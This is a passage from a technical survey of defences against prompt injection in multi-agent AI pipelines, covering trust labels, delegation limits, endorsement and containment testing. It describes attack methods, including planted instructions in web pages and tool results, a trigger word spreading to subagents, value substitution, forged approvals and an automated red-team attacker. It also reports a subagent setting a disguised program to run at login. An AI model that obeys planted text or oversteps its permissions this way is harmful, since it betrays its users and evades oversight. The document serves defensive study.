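| An agent writes so much that the receiver loses sight of its own instructions | 28% |
| A message imitates the format of a system message | 34% |
| An agent requests work from agents outside the intended chain | 26% |

The average is 31%. If signing had stopped the other three attacks completely but had no effect on the first, the average would still be 36/4 = 9%, over three times the reported 2.8%. Signing must therefore have reduced the first attack from 36% to 11.2% or less. The paper doesn't explain how. Perhaps the researchers inserted their test messages from outside the agents, so the messages had no signature, or perhaps the receiving agents used the record of contributors to reject some of them. In either case, the result would not show that a signature stops a hijacked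 agent.

A smaller problem is that the paper's overall result doesn't match its category results. It reports a 4.2% attack success rate with all four defences, but weighting the rate for each category by its number of attacks gives about 3.2%. The paper tested three older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and reported the highest success rate among them.

Signatures are still useful because they stop an outsider from posing as the Validator and reveal whether anyone has changed a message in transit. But the receiver also needs to know which part of the message is an instruction and where each piece of data came from. The sending agent's ordinary software could attach that information, with a trust label for each value, and sign it along with the text. The model shouldn't write the labels, because an injection could then control which ones it writes.

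### Passing on authority

An agent that delegates a task to a subagent also gives it some of its own context and permissions. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) examined how OpenClaw does this and found that a subagent could receive its parent's full memory and nearly all of its parent's tools, whatever its task.

In one test, testers told the main agent to read out a certain file whenever a message contained the word "popcorn". Then, without mentioning the file, they had it create a subagent to tell jokes about history. When they sent the subagent the word, it read out the file. The instruction was harmless and came from the user, but a planted one could spread in the same way. In another test, a subagent made a disguised program executable, ran it and set it to start at every login, and OpenClaw did not intervene.

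Removing a planted instruction from the parent may not be enough either, because a subagent keeps the copy it received in its memory when it was created. Cai and colleagues reproduced the weaknesses with models from five other companies, which suggests that the framework is responsible. Two other frameworks, Hermes and Agent Zero, start each subagent from a shorter prompt written for its role, so the parent passes on less.

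Cai and colleagues propose several fixes but report no measured tests of them. One is a registry that limits each agent to the tools its role needs and prevents a parent agent from granting permissions it doesn't have. Another divides the parent's memory into labelled segments and gives a subagent only those within its clearance. The labels run from public to privileged, so they indicate how secret each segment is. An instruction from a public web page could be labelled public and pass to every subagent, unless segments also had a trust label.

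Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, gives precise rules for limiting authority at each step. An agent's scope consists of the resources it may use (R), the types of action it may take (A), the classes of data it may handle (D) and the combinations of actions it may not perform (X). When it delegates, the software combines its scope with the scope for the new agent's role:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

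Permissions can therefore only shrink along the chain, and prohibitions can only accumulate. The software also limits things such as the number of delegations and irreversible actions. A new agent starts with its parent's counts, so delegating doesn't reset them.

Muruaga's rules address the weakness that AppOmni found in ServiceNow, where an agent that read planted text could recruit a more powerful one. Under these rules, when acting for the first agent, the recruited agent could do only what the first agent was allowed to do. However, an orchestrator needs every permission that its subagents will use. If a false error message misleads the orchestrator, it can still tell a subagent with email access to send an email, despite the limits on its subagents.

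Muruaga tested the rules in 99 delegation scenarios with two to eight steps, and the software made the expected decision every time. These tests show that the software follows its rules, but not how often those rules would stop an attack in practice. His larger tests involved single agents. In one, he inserted the attacker's tool call directly into AgentDojo runs, as if the injection had always worked. The checks stopped every attempt to send data or money out, whereas 75% to 100% of these attempts had succeeded without them, depending on the suite. Of 609 attacks of all kinds, 18 still got through, 14 of them because the attacker wanted the same type of action as the user, such as creating a calendar event. Even with simulated human approval for some blocked actions, utility fell by 8.6 percentage points.

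The rules are weakest when one permitted action is enough to cause harm. On another benchmark, InjecAgent, they blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, which require reading it and then sending it. But 60.4% of the 510 attacks that needed only one harmful action succeeded. The rules also permit an email to the wrong address unless the scope names the allowed recipients. An attacker can read the data in one session and send it in another, because the software tracks combinations only within a session. The operator also has to list the forbidden combinations correctly. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list, 39.9% of the attempted data thefts succeeded.

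### Harm divided among several agents

A harmful task may look harmless to each agent that handles part of it. One agent reads a file containing a password, another rewrites the contents and a third emails the result. Dai, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *SafeFlow*, tried to catch such cases by carrying warning labels from step to step. (SafeFlow, published in July 2026, is not the same system as SAFEFLOW from 2025.)

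SafeFlow's seven labels are categories of risk rather than levels of trust. They describe what a step does or where its risk lies, such as reading credentials, sending data outside or trying to override instructions. The software copies the labels along a graph of the agents' tasks, messages and tool calls, and holds back any irreversible action until it has checked the whole path. In the example, the final email would carry the credentials label even if the third agent never saw the original file. The software releases the email only if the task requires it and the recipient is authorised.

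This last decision follows fixed rules, but some of their inputs come from language models. A model helps assign the initial labels, and another model call reconstructs each step's context. A model may explain its reasoning but can't remove a label. If it misses a label at the start, however, the rules may have nothing to act on, so SafeFlow can't offer the guarantee that a trust lattice provides when its labels are correct.

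Averaged over four benchmarks, SafeFlow reduced the attack success rate from 69.3% to 12.7%. The best of three rival defences reduced it to 27.5%. SafeFlow completed 89% to 92% of the harmless tasks, compared with 94% to 97% with no defence. When Dai and colleagues disguised the harmful requests with known jailbreak techniques, between 19.1% and 32.3% succeeded. The benchmarks cover harmful requests from users as well as planted text, so these figures aren't comparable with those from AgentDojo. A failure rate of one in eight would be too high for a pipeline that handles payments. However, delaying an irreversible action until the software can check the full path could also work with more reliable labels.

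### Where labels disappear

An agent can lose labels internally even if the protocol between agents preserves them. During a long task, an agent may run out of room in its context, and the software may then have a model replace the older part of the conversation with a summary, a step called compaction. If the software saves the summary as plain text, a line giving the address for a supplier's correspondence no longer shows that the address came from a web page. Software that checks provenance could then treat the address as trusted when the agent writes its next message. To prevent this, the software has to label the summary with the meet of the labels on everything that went into it, or keep the original values in labelled variables outside the conversation.

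Agents can also influence one another without sending a message. In another test by Cai and colleagues, a main agent checked that a shared file contained the word "SAFE" and recorded the file as verified. Meanwhile, a subagent overwrote the file with "COMPROMISED". The main agent received no notice of the change, so its record still described the file as safe.

A planted instruction could also travel through a shared file. A protocol like multi-CaMeL would not detect it, because the protocol checks only the calls that agents make through its own interface. If an agent reads the file through a monitored tool, the software can label the contents EXTERNAL. If the agent opens the file some other way, for example by running its own code, the software may not detect the read.

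## Why does trust run down along a pipeline, and who may restore it?

A meet can lower a trust label but never raise it, so an agent that remembers what it has read can only become less trusted. If agents pass labels on at every hand-over, this label creep can spread from one agent to the whole pipeline.

### How one web page can block an unrelated meeting

Suppose an Orchestrator runs four agents in a system with two trust levels. All five start out trusted and keep their memories between tasks. The Researcher fetches a supplier's page so that the Executor can email a summary to the manager. A Clerk then looks up the manager's free hours in the company calendar so that a Scheduler can book a meeting. Every message goes through the Orchestrator.

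| Step | Label afterwards |
|---|---|
| The Researcher fetches the page | Researcher: trusted ∧ untrusted = untrusted |
| The Researcher sends its summary to the Orchestrator | Orchestrator: untrusted |
| The Orchestrator forwards the summary to the Executor, which calls the email tool | Executor: untrusted |
| The Clerk looks up the free hours | Clerk: trusted |
| The Clerk's answer goes through the Orchestrator to the Scheduler, which calls the booking tool | Scheduler: untrusted |

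If the booking tool requires a trusted caller, it rejects the meeting request, even though the supplier's page had nothing to do with the meeting. The Orchestrator will also lower the trust label of every later task until someone clears its memory.

An agent can lose its trusted status quickly even if untrusted data is rare. If each item an agent reads has an independent probability q of being untrusted, the agent is still trusted after n items with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. With q at 5%, that probability drops below one half at the 14th item.

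If the Researcher could write directly to the Executor, and the Clerk to the Scheduler, the Orchestrator would never receive the summary and the meeting could go ahead. So label creep depends partly on which agents can message each other.

### How the layout of a pipeline affects label creep

At the University of Wisconsin-Madison, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated label creep on over 9,000 randomly generated tasks, without using a language model. Each task was a set of tool calls, some of which needed the results of others. The labels had two levels of sensitivity. Certain tools introduced the high level, any agent that received it kept it, and nothing could remove it. The measure of lost utility for a task τ and a layout G was

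L(τ, G) = high-sensitivity tool calls / all tool calls

A call counts as high-sensitivity if it introduces the high label or runs in an agent that already has it. Some loss is unavoidable, so Gregory and colleagues also compared each layout with an ideal one, G_min, which has a direct link wherever one agent needs another's result and no other links:

L_excess(τ, G) = L(τ, G) − L(τ, G_min)

If "untrusted" replaces "high-sensitivity" in the example, three of the four tool calls count as lost when messages go through the Orchestrator, and two count as lost when messages use direct links. The excess loss is therefore one quarter of the calls.

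The main simulations used tasks of 20 tool calls. With five tool-using agents and four sensitive calls, the excess loss was about 5 percentage points for a star, where all messages go through one hub; about 4 for a hierarchy with managers and a supervisor; and about 3 for a ring. A mesh, where every agent can write to every other, did as well as the ideal layout.

Across nine layouts, loss tended to fall as density (the share of possible links that exist) rose, with a rank correlation of −0.96. The sample is small, though, and density isn't the only factor. If we count the agents that only pass messages on, the star is denser than the hierarchy, with 5 of 15 possible links compared with 7 of 28, yet it did worse. This may be because one sensitive message through the hub affects everything that goes through it later.

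Increasing the number of tool-using agents from 5 to 20 reduced the loss, since each agent's separate context limits how far a label can spread. But it also added links to monitor, and Gregory and colleagues use the number of links as a proxy for how much work enforcement takes. A mesh grows from 10 links with 5 agents to 190 with 20. They suggest random networks with fewer links as a compromise, because one with a link probability of 0.3 came close to the mesh and should need 70% fewer links on average. However, the five-agent network they drew with that probability happened to have a density of 0.7, so it had only 30% fewer links than the mesh.

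Grouping the sensitive tools in a few agents reduced the loss in every layout. Loss fell most in the ideal layout, so the excess loss of the star, ring and hierarchy over the ideal grew.

The simulation models secrecy, but untrusted labels spread the same way, with a meet in place of a join. The ranking of the layouts and the benefit of grouping should therefore carry over to trust. To limit label creep, an operator could give all the tools that read outside content to as few agents as possible.

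The size of the loss applies less directly to trust labels. The measure counts every call by an affected agent, including the one that fetches the supplier's page, but a tool that only reads the web doesn't need a trusted caller. The measure is therefore an upper limit on the share of calls that the software would block because of their labels. Extra links may also do more harm than the simulation suggests, since each is another path for an injection and another place where the software can lose a label. Changing the layout can't solve the whole problem, since even the ideal layout lost utility.

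### Compartments that keep their tools

A subagent can read untrusted data without lowering its caller's label if its answer comes back sealed. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, enforce this with a system called ELBA. An agent in ELBA acts by writing a Haskell program, and ordinary software checks the program's types before running it. The types determine which kinds of action the program may contain, so the software rejects any program that contains a forbidden kind.

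The agent handles something untrusted by calling a subagent inside toLabeled, the compartment command described earlier. In the example, the Orchestrator could run the Researcher in a compartment and put the summary in the email body without opening it. The Orchestrator would still be trusted when the Clerk's answer arrived, so the Scheduler could book the meeting.

The quarantined model in Willison's Dual LLM pattern has no tools, but ELBA's subagents can keep theirs because each tool checks the calling subagent's current label. A Researcher that has read one page can still fetch another, but it can't use a tool that requires more trust. This applies the rule David C cited, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever supplied the information.

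Zhou and colleagues compared ELBA with CaMeL on AgentDojo's Slack suite, using four recent models. With policies on, ELBA completed 8 to 10 of the 21 tasks and CaMeL completed 4 to 6. Both resisted all the standard attacks even with policies off, so the researchers simulated an injection that always takes over the subagent. Whenever a subagent received planted text, they replaced its real task with that text. Depending on the model, 16% to 42% of these attacks succeeded with policies off, and none of the 735 attacks on each model succeeded with policies on.

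The policies also reduced the share of tasks completed under these attacks, from 67–76% to 40–48%. A compartment protects its caller only while the answer stays sealed, but in some tasks the agent must read the answer to choose the next step. ELBA took about three times as long as CaMeL, partly because it called the model again in response to data.

### Dropping the labels of unused inputs

Label creep would also be slower if software could tell which inputs a model had used. In 2024, Siddiqui and colleagues proposed a method for this called permissive information-flow analysis. As *Agent libOS* (2026) describes it, the method identifies the inputs that influenced an output, then generates the output again from a restricted context. The new output can have a less restrictive label because the model didn't see the other inputs. However, the discarded inputs can still influence the new output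 if they affected the software's decision about which inputs to keep.

In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) keep the original output and remove the labels of inputs that the model seems not to have used. Their tool measures attention, the mechanism through which a transformer, the usual kind of language model, moves information between positions in the text. They prove that, to a first approximation, an input can't affect the output if no chain of attention connects them. But in practice every input receives at least a little attention, and they also prove that an input that receives very little can still determine the output. Sightline therefore learns from labelled examples which patterns of attention indicate that an input was really used. It sets its threshold so that it should miss no more than a chosen share of real influences.

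On AgentDojo tasks run with a small model, Qwen3-8B, Sightline removed 50.0% of the label creep, meaning labels that came from unused inputs. It also removed 3.9% of the labels it should have kept, averaged over runs (the episode miss rate). An integrity policy using the remaining labels stopped all 34 attack calls in the test, but with so few calls, that result is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 8%.

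The same study shows a weakness in a simpler method mentioned earlier, rerunning the model without an input to see whether its answer changes. When the prompt contained two extra copies of a value, removing the original often didn't change the answer, because the model could use a copy. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the removal method scored between 54 and 69, depending on the model, at telling the original from irrelevant text, while Sightline scored at least 99. An attacker could exploit this by writing the same email address on the page three times.

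Planted text can also influence an agent without any of the attacker's words appearing in the output. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives examples in which an agent paraphrases the text, chooses a different tool because of it, or stores it and uses it days later. The paper's tool, NeuroTaint, looks for such influences in the records of a finished run. It tracks where stored data came from and compares the wording and meaning of each source with the arguments of later tool calls. If it finds no match, a language model judges whether the agent would have made the same call without that source.

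In a test with 400 scenarios, NeuroTaint found 187 of 200 real influences and raised 16 false alarms. Ten of the 13 influences it missed were recognisable only by meaning, mostly because the agents had paraphrased the text several times. This detection rate is good for an audit, but software that drops labels when it finds no evidence of influence would wrongly drop them in such cases.

One missed influence is enough to break the containment argument, and everything that later agents derive from the mislabelled output may also have too high a label. The number of hand-overs then matters again. If the software loses an untrusted label with independent probability α at each of n hand-overs, the probability of losing it somewhere along the way is

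1 − (1 − α)ⁿ

This is about 40% after ten hand-overs when α is 5%. Sightline's bound on misses is only an average, and it assumes that the data in use resembles the data used to set the threshold. An attacker can look for text the tool misses, so that assumption is hard to rely on. Selective propagation seems better suited to audits, or to actions an operator can undo, than to payments.

### Endorsement by format

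None of these methods helps when untrusted data should influence the action, such as when the user wants to write to the contact named on the supplier's page. Someone then has to endorse the address, ideally only for "a defined purpose", as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* puts it. PACT's certificates are similarly limited.

Endorsing any value that has the right format would stop many injections, since a value such as an email address leaves little room for instructions, but an attacker could still replace the genuine address with their own. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) call this value substitution in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, and they built test cases in which the planted value has the same type as the genuine one.

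Their own system, SA-CUA, controls a computer through its screen and uses what they call robust endorsement. The value under review may influence the check only by matching or failing to match. A component that never sees the value works out the expected value from trusted sources, and ordinary code compares the two. For the supplier, the software could look up the contact's address in the company's own records and endorse the address on the page only if the two match. The page's author could make the check fail but couldn't get a different address endorsed.

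This protection is strongest when the software expects exactly one value. SA-CUA also allows a set of acceptable values or a pattern, and an attacker may then choose among the values that fit. If any address in the user's contacts were acceptable, an attacker could use the page to redirect the email to the wrong contact. Robust endorsement also can't approve a new supplier's address if no trusted source contains it. Even so, in one test with Qwen3.8-27B, SA-CUA completed 86.2% of the tasks, compared with 18.5% for a version of CaMeL adapted to computer use, and no attack succeeded.

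### Endorsement by a reviewing model

A second model could judge whether a value is suitable, but the value may influence that judgment. In an example from Seip and colleagues, a user wants a Python package that prints coloured text, and the agent finds the name "termcolor" in a forum post. A reviewing model could confirm that this is a suitable package. But an attacker could supply a long "name" containing a claim that it is the right package and an instruction for the reader to send data somewhere.

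Reviewing models also miss attacks even when they know where to look. In the NeuroTaint study, models reviewed the 203 flows that the tool had flagged, 187 of which were real attacks. From the reported rates, GPT-4.1-mini blocked 126 of the attacks and Claude Opus 4.6 blocked 179, and neither blocked a harmless flow. Newer models would probably do better, but if a reviewer can raise trust labels, one mistake is enough to let an attack through. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) found that many reviewing models approve risky actions much more often when a summary doesn't mention that the authorisation was never verified.

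*Agent libOS* uses such models only to veto an action or refer it for further review, never to permit one, so an attacker who deceives the reviewer gains nothing that the other checks wouldn't already allow.

### Why a forged approval is an attack on endorsement

An attacker who can write only untrusted text can still try to make the software raise that text's label. Suppose the attacker puts an address on the supplier's page, with a claim that the user has already confirmed it. Both the address and the claim are EXTERNAL. If the software raises the address to USER because of the claim, the attacker has in effect endorsed their own address.

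The programming language that Garby and colleagues designed prevents this. In the notation used here, endorsing a value to a target level t gives it the label

t ∧ pc

where pc is the trust level of whatever led the program to make the endorsement. If the program acted on the page's claim, pc is EXTERNAL, and USER ∧ EXTERNAL = EXTERNAL. The command runs, but the address stays untrusted. If the user confirms the address through a separate button that no agent can press, pc is USER and the label rises.

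Genuine approvals can cause trouble, as the forged ones did in Safin and colleagues' experiment. *Approval Integrity and Recovery in LLM Answer Publication* (2026) describes how an application can approve one answer and then publish another under the same approval. If the approval still applies after a rewrite, whoever influenced the rewrite gains authority over the final text. The remedy is to tie the approval to the exact content. If the Validator approves a summary and another agent then shortens it, the shortened version needs a new approval.

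### How often must the agent ask a person?

A person can endorse data that no trusted record confirms, but people who get too many requests may start approving them without thinking. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* therefore measures how much an agent can do without asking. It defines v(run) as the number of tool calls in a run that fail the policy and so need approval. Two measures follow:

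human load = sum of v(run) over all successfully completed tasks

TCR@k = tasks completed with at most k approvals each / all tasks

The paper compares four agents on AgentDojo, and the table shows results with OpenAI's o3-mini. TCR@0 is the task completion rate (TCR) for tasks that the agent completes on its own, as a share of all tasks. The basic agent has no labels and must ask the user before every consequential action, as many commercial agents do. The other three ask only when a call fails the policy. One of them, Prudentia, is a new version of FIDES that has the policies in advance and must justify opening an untrusted variable. It can also ask the user to endorse the data inside.

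| Agent | Human load | Tasks completed without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Basic with labels | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

With a later model, o4-mini, Prudentia had a larger advantage in human load, at 19.2 compared with 36.8 for FIDES. However, it completed slightly fewer tasks than FIDES when approvals were unlimited (73.2% against 75.7%).

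Whether FIDES makes an agent more useful depends on what the operator would allow without it. If the operator would otherwise require approval for every consequential action, FIDES roughly doubles the number of tasks the agent can complete alone. An operator willing to let an unprotected agent act alone would lose utility. Tests of defences usually compare a protected agent that may never ask for approval with an unprotected one that can do anything, and on that comparison FIDES seemed to lose a great deal of utility.

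Prudentia saves approvals partly by asking about data instead of actions. Suppose an email contains a to-do list with ten items, each requiring a consequential tool call. If the user endorses the email, the agent can complete the list after one request. If the agent reads the email without endorsement, it needs ten approvals. But the single request carries more risk, because a user who overlooks an item planted by an attacker won't get another chance to stop it. The human load doesn't reflect this added risk because it counts only requests.

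These tests involved no people. The researchers counted the approvals needed in runs without attacks and assumed that a person would grant them and would reject any call caused by an injection. The count measures how often an agent has to ask, not how well people answer. Fewer requests should let people give each one more attention, but an attacker may also try to manipulate what the request displays. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* suggests showing the data's labels and origin, and the attacker can't control the labels, at least. For the supplier email, the user would then see that the address came from the supplier's page, information that was unavailable to the Executor.

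## How is containment tested?

If a tester plants an instruction on the supplier's page 100 times and no email goes to the attacker, the attack success rate is zero, but the email tool's label check may not have stopped anything. The Researcher may have ignored the instruction or never opened the page. The Validator may have left out the address. Or the attack may have failed because it lacked a signing key that a real intruder could steal.

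An attack has to get through several stages, and its overall chance of success is a product:

P(harm) = P(read) × P(passed on | read) × P(attempted | passed on) × P(allowed | attempted)

If any factor is zero, the product is zero. Containment depends on the last factor, and only attacks that reach the check provide evidence about that factor.

In the ELBA tests described earlier, the models resisted every standard attack even with ELBA's policies off, so a zero success rate with the policies on would not have shown whether the policies worked. Zhou and colleagues could test the policies only after forcing subagents to obey the planted text. AgentDojo's scoring code also raised false alarms in 29 of 2,940 runs, which the researchers resolved by reading the runs.

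### Following a marker through the pipeline

A tester can find out where an attack stopped by putting a harmless marker in the planted text and looking for it at each stage. Wang (2026), in *Kill-Chain Canaries*, did this with five models in 950 runs. A kill chain is the series of steps an attacker has to complete, and a canary is a planted item that reveals where data has gone. Wang's canary was a random code that an agent would hardly write by accident. Software searched the tool calls for it and recorded four stages:

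- Exposed: the marker appears in something a tool returns to an agent.
- Persisted: an agent writes the marker to shared memory.
- Relayed: a second agent reads it from that memory.
- Executed: the marker appears in the arguments of a tool that sends something out.

The agents were asked to summarise a document and email the summary to a supervisor. The planted text added an instruction to send a message to an outside address. A hijacked agent could do both, so a tester who checked only that the supervisor got the summary could miss the attack.

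Wang planted text in six places: web pages, stored memory, tool results, PDF files, invisible text in PDF files, and audio transcripts. The five defence conditions were no defence, a keyword filter on what agents write to memory, a second model that screens outgoing tool queries, markers around tool results marking them as documents, and all three defences together. The 950 runs included 764 text runs, of which 256 were clean controls rather than attacks.

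The table shows how many attacks reached the executed stage in text runs with no defence.

| Model | Text already in memory | Web page, two agents sharing a memory | Text in a tool result | Request to raise privileges first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12 of 12 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 28 |
| DeepSeek Chat v3 | 0 of 24 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 1 of 28 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 36 | 3 of 20 | 0 of 36 | 1 of 36 |
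| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Only the two-agent test covers all four stages. The first agent read a web page and wrote a summary to memory, and the second agent worked from the summary. Both Claude models left the marker out of the summary every time, and GPT-5-mini left it out in 17 of 20 runs. Whenever the marker did get into memory, the second agent failed to stop it and it reached execution.

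DeepSeek's results depend heavily on where the tester plants the text. It would have scored perfectly on a test that used only stored memory, but every attack would have succeeded in a test that used only tool results. Wang suggests that DeepSeek trusts stored notes less than live tool results, but says its outward behaviour can't confirm this. The numbers in the last column are probably low because that attack was openly hostile, and Wang doesn't count them as evidence that the models resist privilege escalation.

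### Which pipeline choices mattered

Wang mainly recommends using a resistant model wherever the pipeline writes to shared memory, to keep injected instructions from reaching later agents. In the supplier pipeline, the choice of model would therefore matter most for the Researcher.

Some of the evidence comes from pairs of different models working on a PDF. When Haiku was the first agent, the marker never reached memory. When GPT-4o-mini was first and Haiku second, the attack succeeded in two of three runs. Wang infers that Haiku may filter planted text when it writes but not when it reads, and treats this as a hypothesis because each pair had only three runs. The abstract of a later version of *Kill-Chain Canaries* makes the stronger claim that routing writes through a verified model "eliminates propagation".

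Wang's own table counts against the hypothesis, because Haiku followed none of the 20 instructions it read from memory in the single-agent test. The results may differ because in the two-agent test GPT-4o-mini had already summarized the planted text, and a summary from another agent may have looked less suspicious than the original.

With GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek, every attack through a web page or a tool result succeeded under all four active defence conditions. Wang attributes this to each defence monitoring the wrong channel. The screening model, for example, checked outgoing queries, while the planted text came in through tool results. This explanation is convincing for the screening model but not for the other defences. The memory filter should have caught the text when the first agent wrote it to memory, as it did in the PDF runs, and by Wang's description the document markers did surround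 tool results. Only 80 attacked text runs used any defence, so it is hard to say more.

The PDF runs also suggest that a filter should check the text software extracts from a document, not the page as a person sees it. Invisible text worked as well as visible text against DeepSeek, and slightly better against GPT-4o-mini (one success in three runs compared with none). GPT-5-mini never opened a PDF in 18 runs. Its attack success rate and utility were both zero there, so the paper's claim that every model was fully exposed doesn't hold for those runs.

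A marker shows where a string of characters went, which isn't always where the attack's influence went. If the Researcher paraphrased the instruction and dropped the code, the software would record that the attack had stopped, even if an email later went to the attacker. The software would also count an agent as hijacked if it quoted the code in a warning. Wang looked for such false alarms in 22 successful attacks and found none, but the table above contains 49 successes. In the supplier pipeline, a tester could use the attacker's address as the marker, with a different address in each run, since the attack can't redirect the email unless the address survives.

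### Giving the attacker more power

Knowing where one attack stopped doesn't show whether a stronger attacker would have got further. Testers can repeat the test with attackers who have more and more power. For the supplier pipeline, the ladder might look like this:

| What the attacker can do | What it means if the email still goes only to the manager |
|---|---|
| Put text on the page, without knowing how the pipeline works | The models may simply have ignored the text |
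| Study the defence and revise the text after each failure | The models are hard to fool, or a check works |
| Decide what every agent writes | Something outside the models stopped the attack |
| Also sign messages with the Validator's key | Something other than the signature stopped it |

A still stronger attacker could change the labels or the policy. The containment argument assumes that nobody hostile can do that, so in that case an email to the attacker would not be evidence against the lattice.

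Safin and colleagues gave their attacker the signing key so that attacks wouldn't fail just because the attacker lacked a credential. Without the key, the signature check might have rejected every forged approval, leaving the separate policy behind it untested. But because the attacker who forged approvals always had the key, the results don't show how much the signature helps against an attacker without it, which Safin and colleagues leave to future work.

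Testers can also learn what each defence contributes by removing one at a time, but this can mislead when defences overlap. If either of two checks would stop an attack alone, removing one changes nothing, so both appear useless. Safin and colleagues avoided this problem by testing both checks together, each alone, and neither. Testing every combination of k defences takes 2ᵏ conditions, which is four for two defences but 1,024 for ten. A compromise that needs fewer conditions is to test no defences, each defence alone, the full set, and the full set with each defence removed in turn, which takes 22 conditions for ten defences.

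### Attackers who know the defence

Many published tests use a fixed list of attacks, often written before the defence existed. A real attacker can read how the defence works, try an attack, and change it if it fails. Adaptive testing lets the tester do the same. It follows the long-standing assumption in cryptography that the attacker knows everything about the system except its secret keys.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that 12 published defences were weak under adaptive testing. Those defences relied on special prompts, training against known attacks, filters that classify text, or a secret the attacker was not supposed to know. None was a trust-label system such as CaMeL or FIDES, so the result doesn't show that labels fail in the same way.

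Nasr and colleagues distinguish adaptive attackers by whether they can inspect the model's internal workings, see the probabilities it gives to possible outputs, or see only its final text. They also allow the attacker plenty of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence can be broken, not how much computation that takes. Even if a test of this kind fails to break a defence, that doesn't prove the defence is secure.

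A label check doesn't depend on how the planted text is worded, so an adaptive attacker gains little from rewriting an instruction until it passes. A good adaptive test would target the assumptions behind containment. It would look for sources whose labels are too high, hand-overs that lose labels, choices that the software doesn't track, and approvals that raise a label based on the attacker's claims. Peters-Gill and colleagues built an attack of this kind against three CaMeL agents. It exploited the way one agent's data became the next agent's instructions, a gap that AgentDojo's standard attacks seldom found.

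### Automated red-teaming

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. It takes people a long time, so AI companies also train models to do it. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a model the company trained to attack its browser agent. The attacking model proposes text to plant, and a simulator shows how the agent would respond, including its reasoning. The attacker then revises the text and tries again. Outsiders can't see the agent's reasoning, so the company's own attacker has an advantage. OpenAI trains the agent on the attacks that succeed and uses them to improve the safeguards around it.

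OpenAI's newer system, described in *GPT‑Red* (2026), trains an attacker, GPT-Red, together with a group of defending models. GPT-Red earns a reward when it causes a genuine failure. The defenders earn a reward for resisting the attack and completing their original task, so they can't do well by refusing everything. Each training scenario specifies what GPT-Red controls, such as an email's body or part of a web page, and what counts as a successful attack.

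OpenAI tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 on a copy of an existing red-teaming challenge that GPT-Red had not trained on. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and human testers in 13%. In a study by Nasr and colleagues, published the previous October, people collectively succeeded in all of a selected set of scenarios, while an automated search succeeded in 69%. The two tests had different targets and rules, so the figures don't measure progress, but a serious test should now include both human and automated attackers.

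GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it achieved all three of its goals against the real agent. The goals included cutting a price and cancelling another customer's order.

GPT-5.6 Sol's low failure rate on GPT-Red's direct injections, 0.05%, may not hold against an unfamiliar attacker, because OpenAI used attacks from GPT-Red to train Sol. OpenAI measured the rate in scenarios kept out of training, but the attacker was the same. These results all come from OpenAI's own account.

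An automated attacker could test containment as well as resistance if it were rewarded for the right event. In the supplier pipeline, it would control only the page and would be rewarded whenever the email tool accepted a recipient that the page had influenced.

### Checking every possible run

Testing with attacks, whether by people or machines, covers only some of the things that could go wrong. Another method is to write a simplified description of the system and have software check everything that could happen in it. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt built two such tools, SLED and SLED-V, for Conflux.

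The tester gives SLED a finite model of the defence that specifies the people and agents involved, their permissions, the data, the tools, the rules for each step, a starting state and a property that must always hold. Wherever the real system would consult a language model, SLED instead tries every action that the rules allow the language model to propose. The result therefore covers an agent that an injection has completely taken over.

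For the supplier pipeline, the property might be that the email tool never uses a recipient labelled EXTERNAL. SLED would list every possible first step, such as the Researcher opening the page, then every step that could follow each of those, and check the property in each resulting state. It reports one of four results:

- It has searched the whole model and found no violation.
- It has found no violation up to a set limit.
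- It has found a violation, which it presents as a list of actions.
- It could not evaluate the model.

SLED exhaustively searched five small models, with 30 or 58 states each, and found no violation. Larger models quickly become too big to search fully. A system with 180 possible moves at each step has about 5.8 million runs of three steps and over a billion runs of four. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt tried SLED on 12 larger environments, and it finished only three of them at a depth of three within the one-hour limit. One of those three had 5.8 million runs at that depth, and at a depth of four SLED had counted 159 million when it reached the time limit.

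The model also has to include any subagents. In a demonstration with 20 tasks, 12 depended on what a nested process would do. SLED couldn't clear any of those 12 until the model included that process. It then cleared seven, and the other five exposed a flaw the researchers had planted.

SLED-V works on a description of the defence's rules that automated solvers can analyse. It also tests whether the security property can fail at all, by weakening one rule at a time and looking for a violation. This is much like removing one defence at a time from a real pipeline. If no weakening causes a violation, the "proof" may only reflect how the tester wrote the description. The reference model for these checks has only one principal, one action and one permission, so it is far simpler than a working system.

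Neither tool examines the deployed code. A model of the pipeline may include a rule that every summary keeps the label of the page it came from, while the real software saves summaries as plain text and loses the label. SLED would then find no violation, even though the real pipeline could still send the email to the attacker. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that watching the real software for a limited time can't settle the matter either, because two programs can behave identically up to the limit and differ at the next step. Their formal model also doesn't cover agents that delegate to one another. A tester could narrow the gap between the model and the real software by giving both the same sequences of actions and investigating every case where their decisions differ.

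### A fair test of coarse and fine labels

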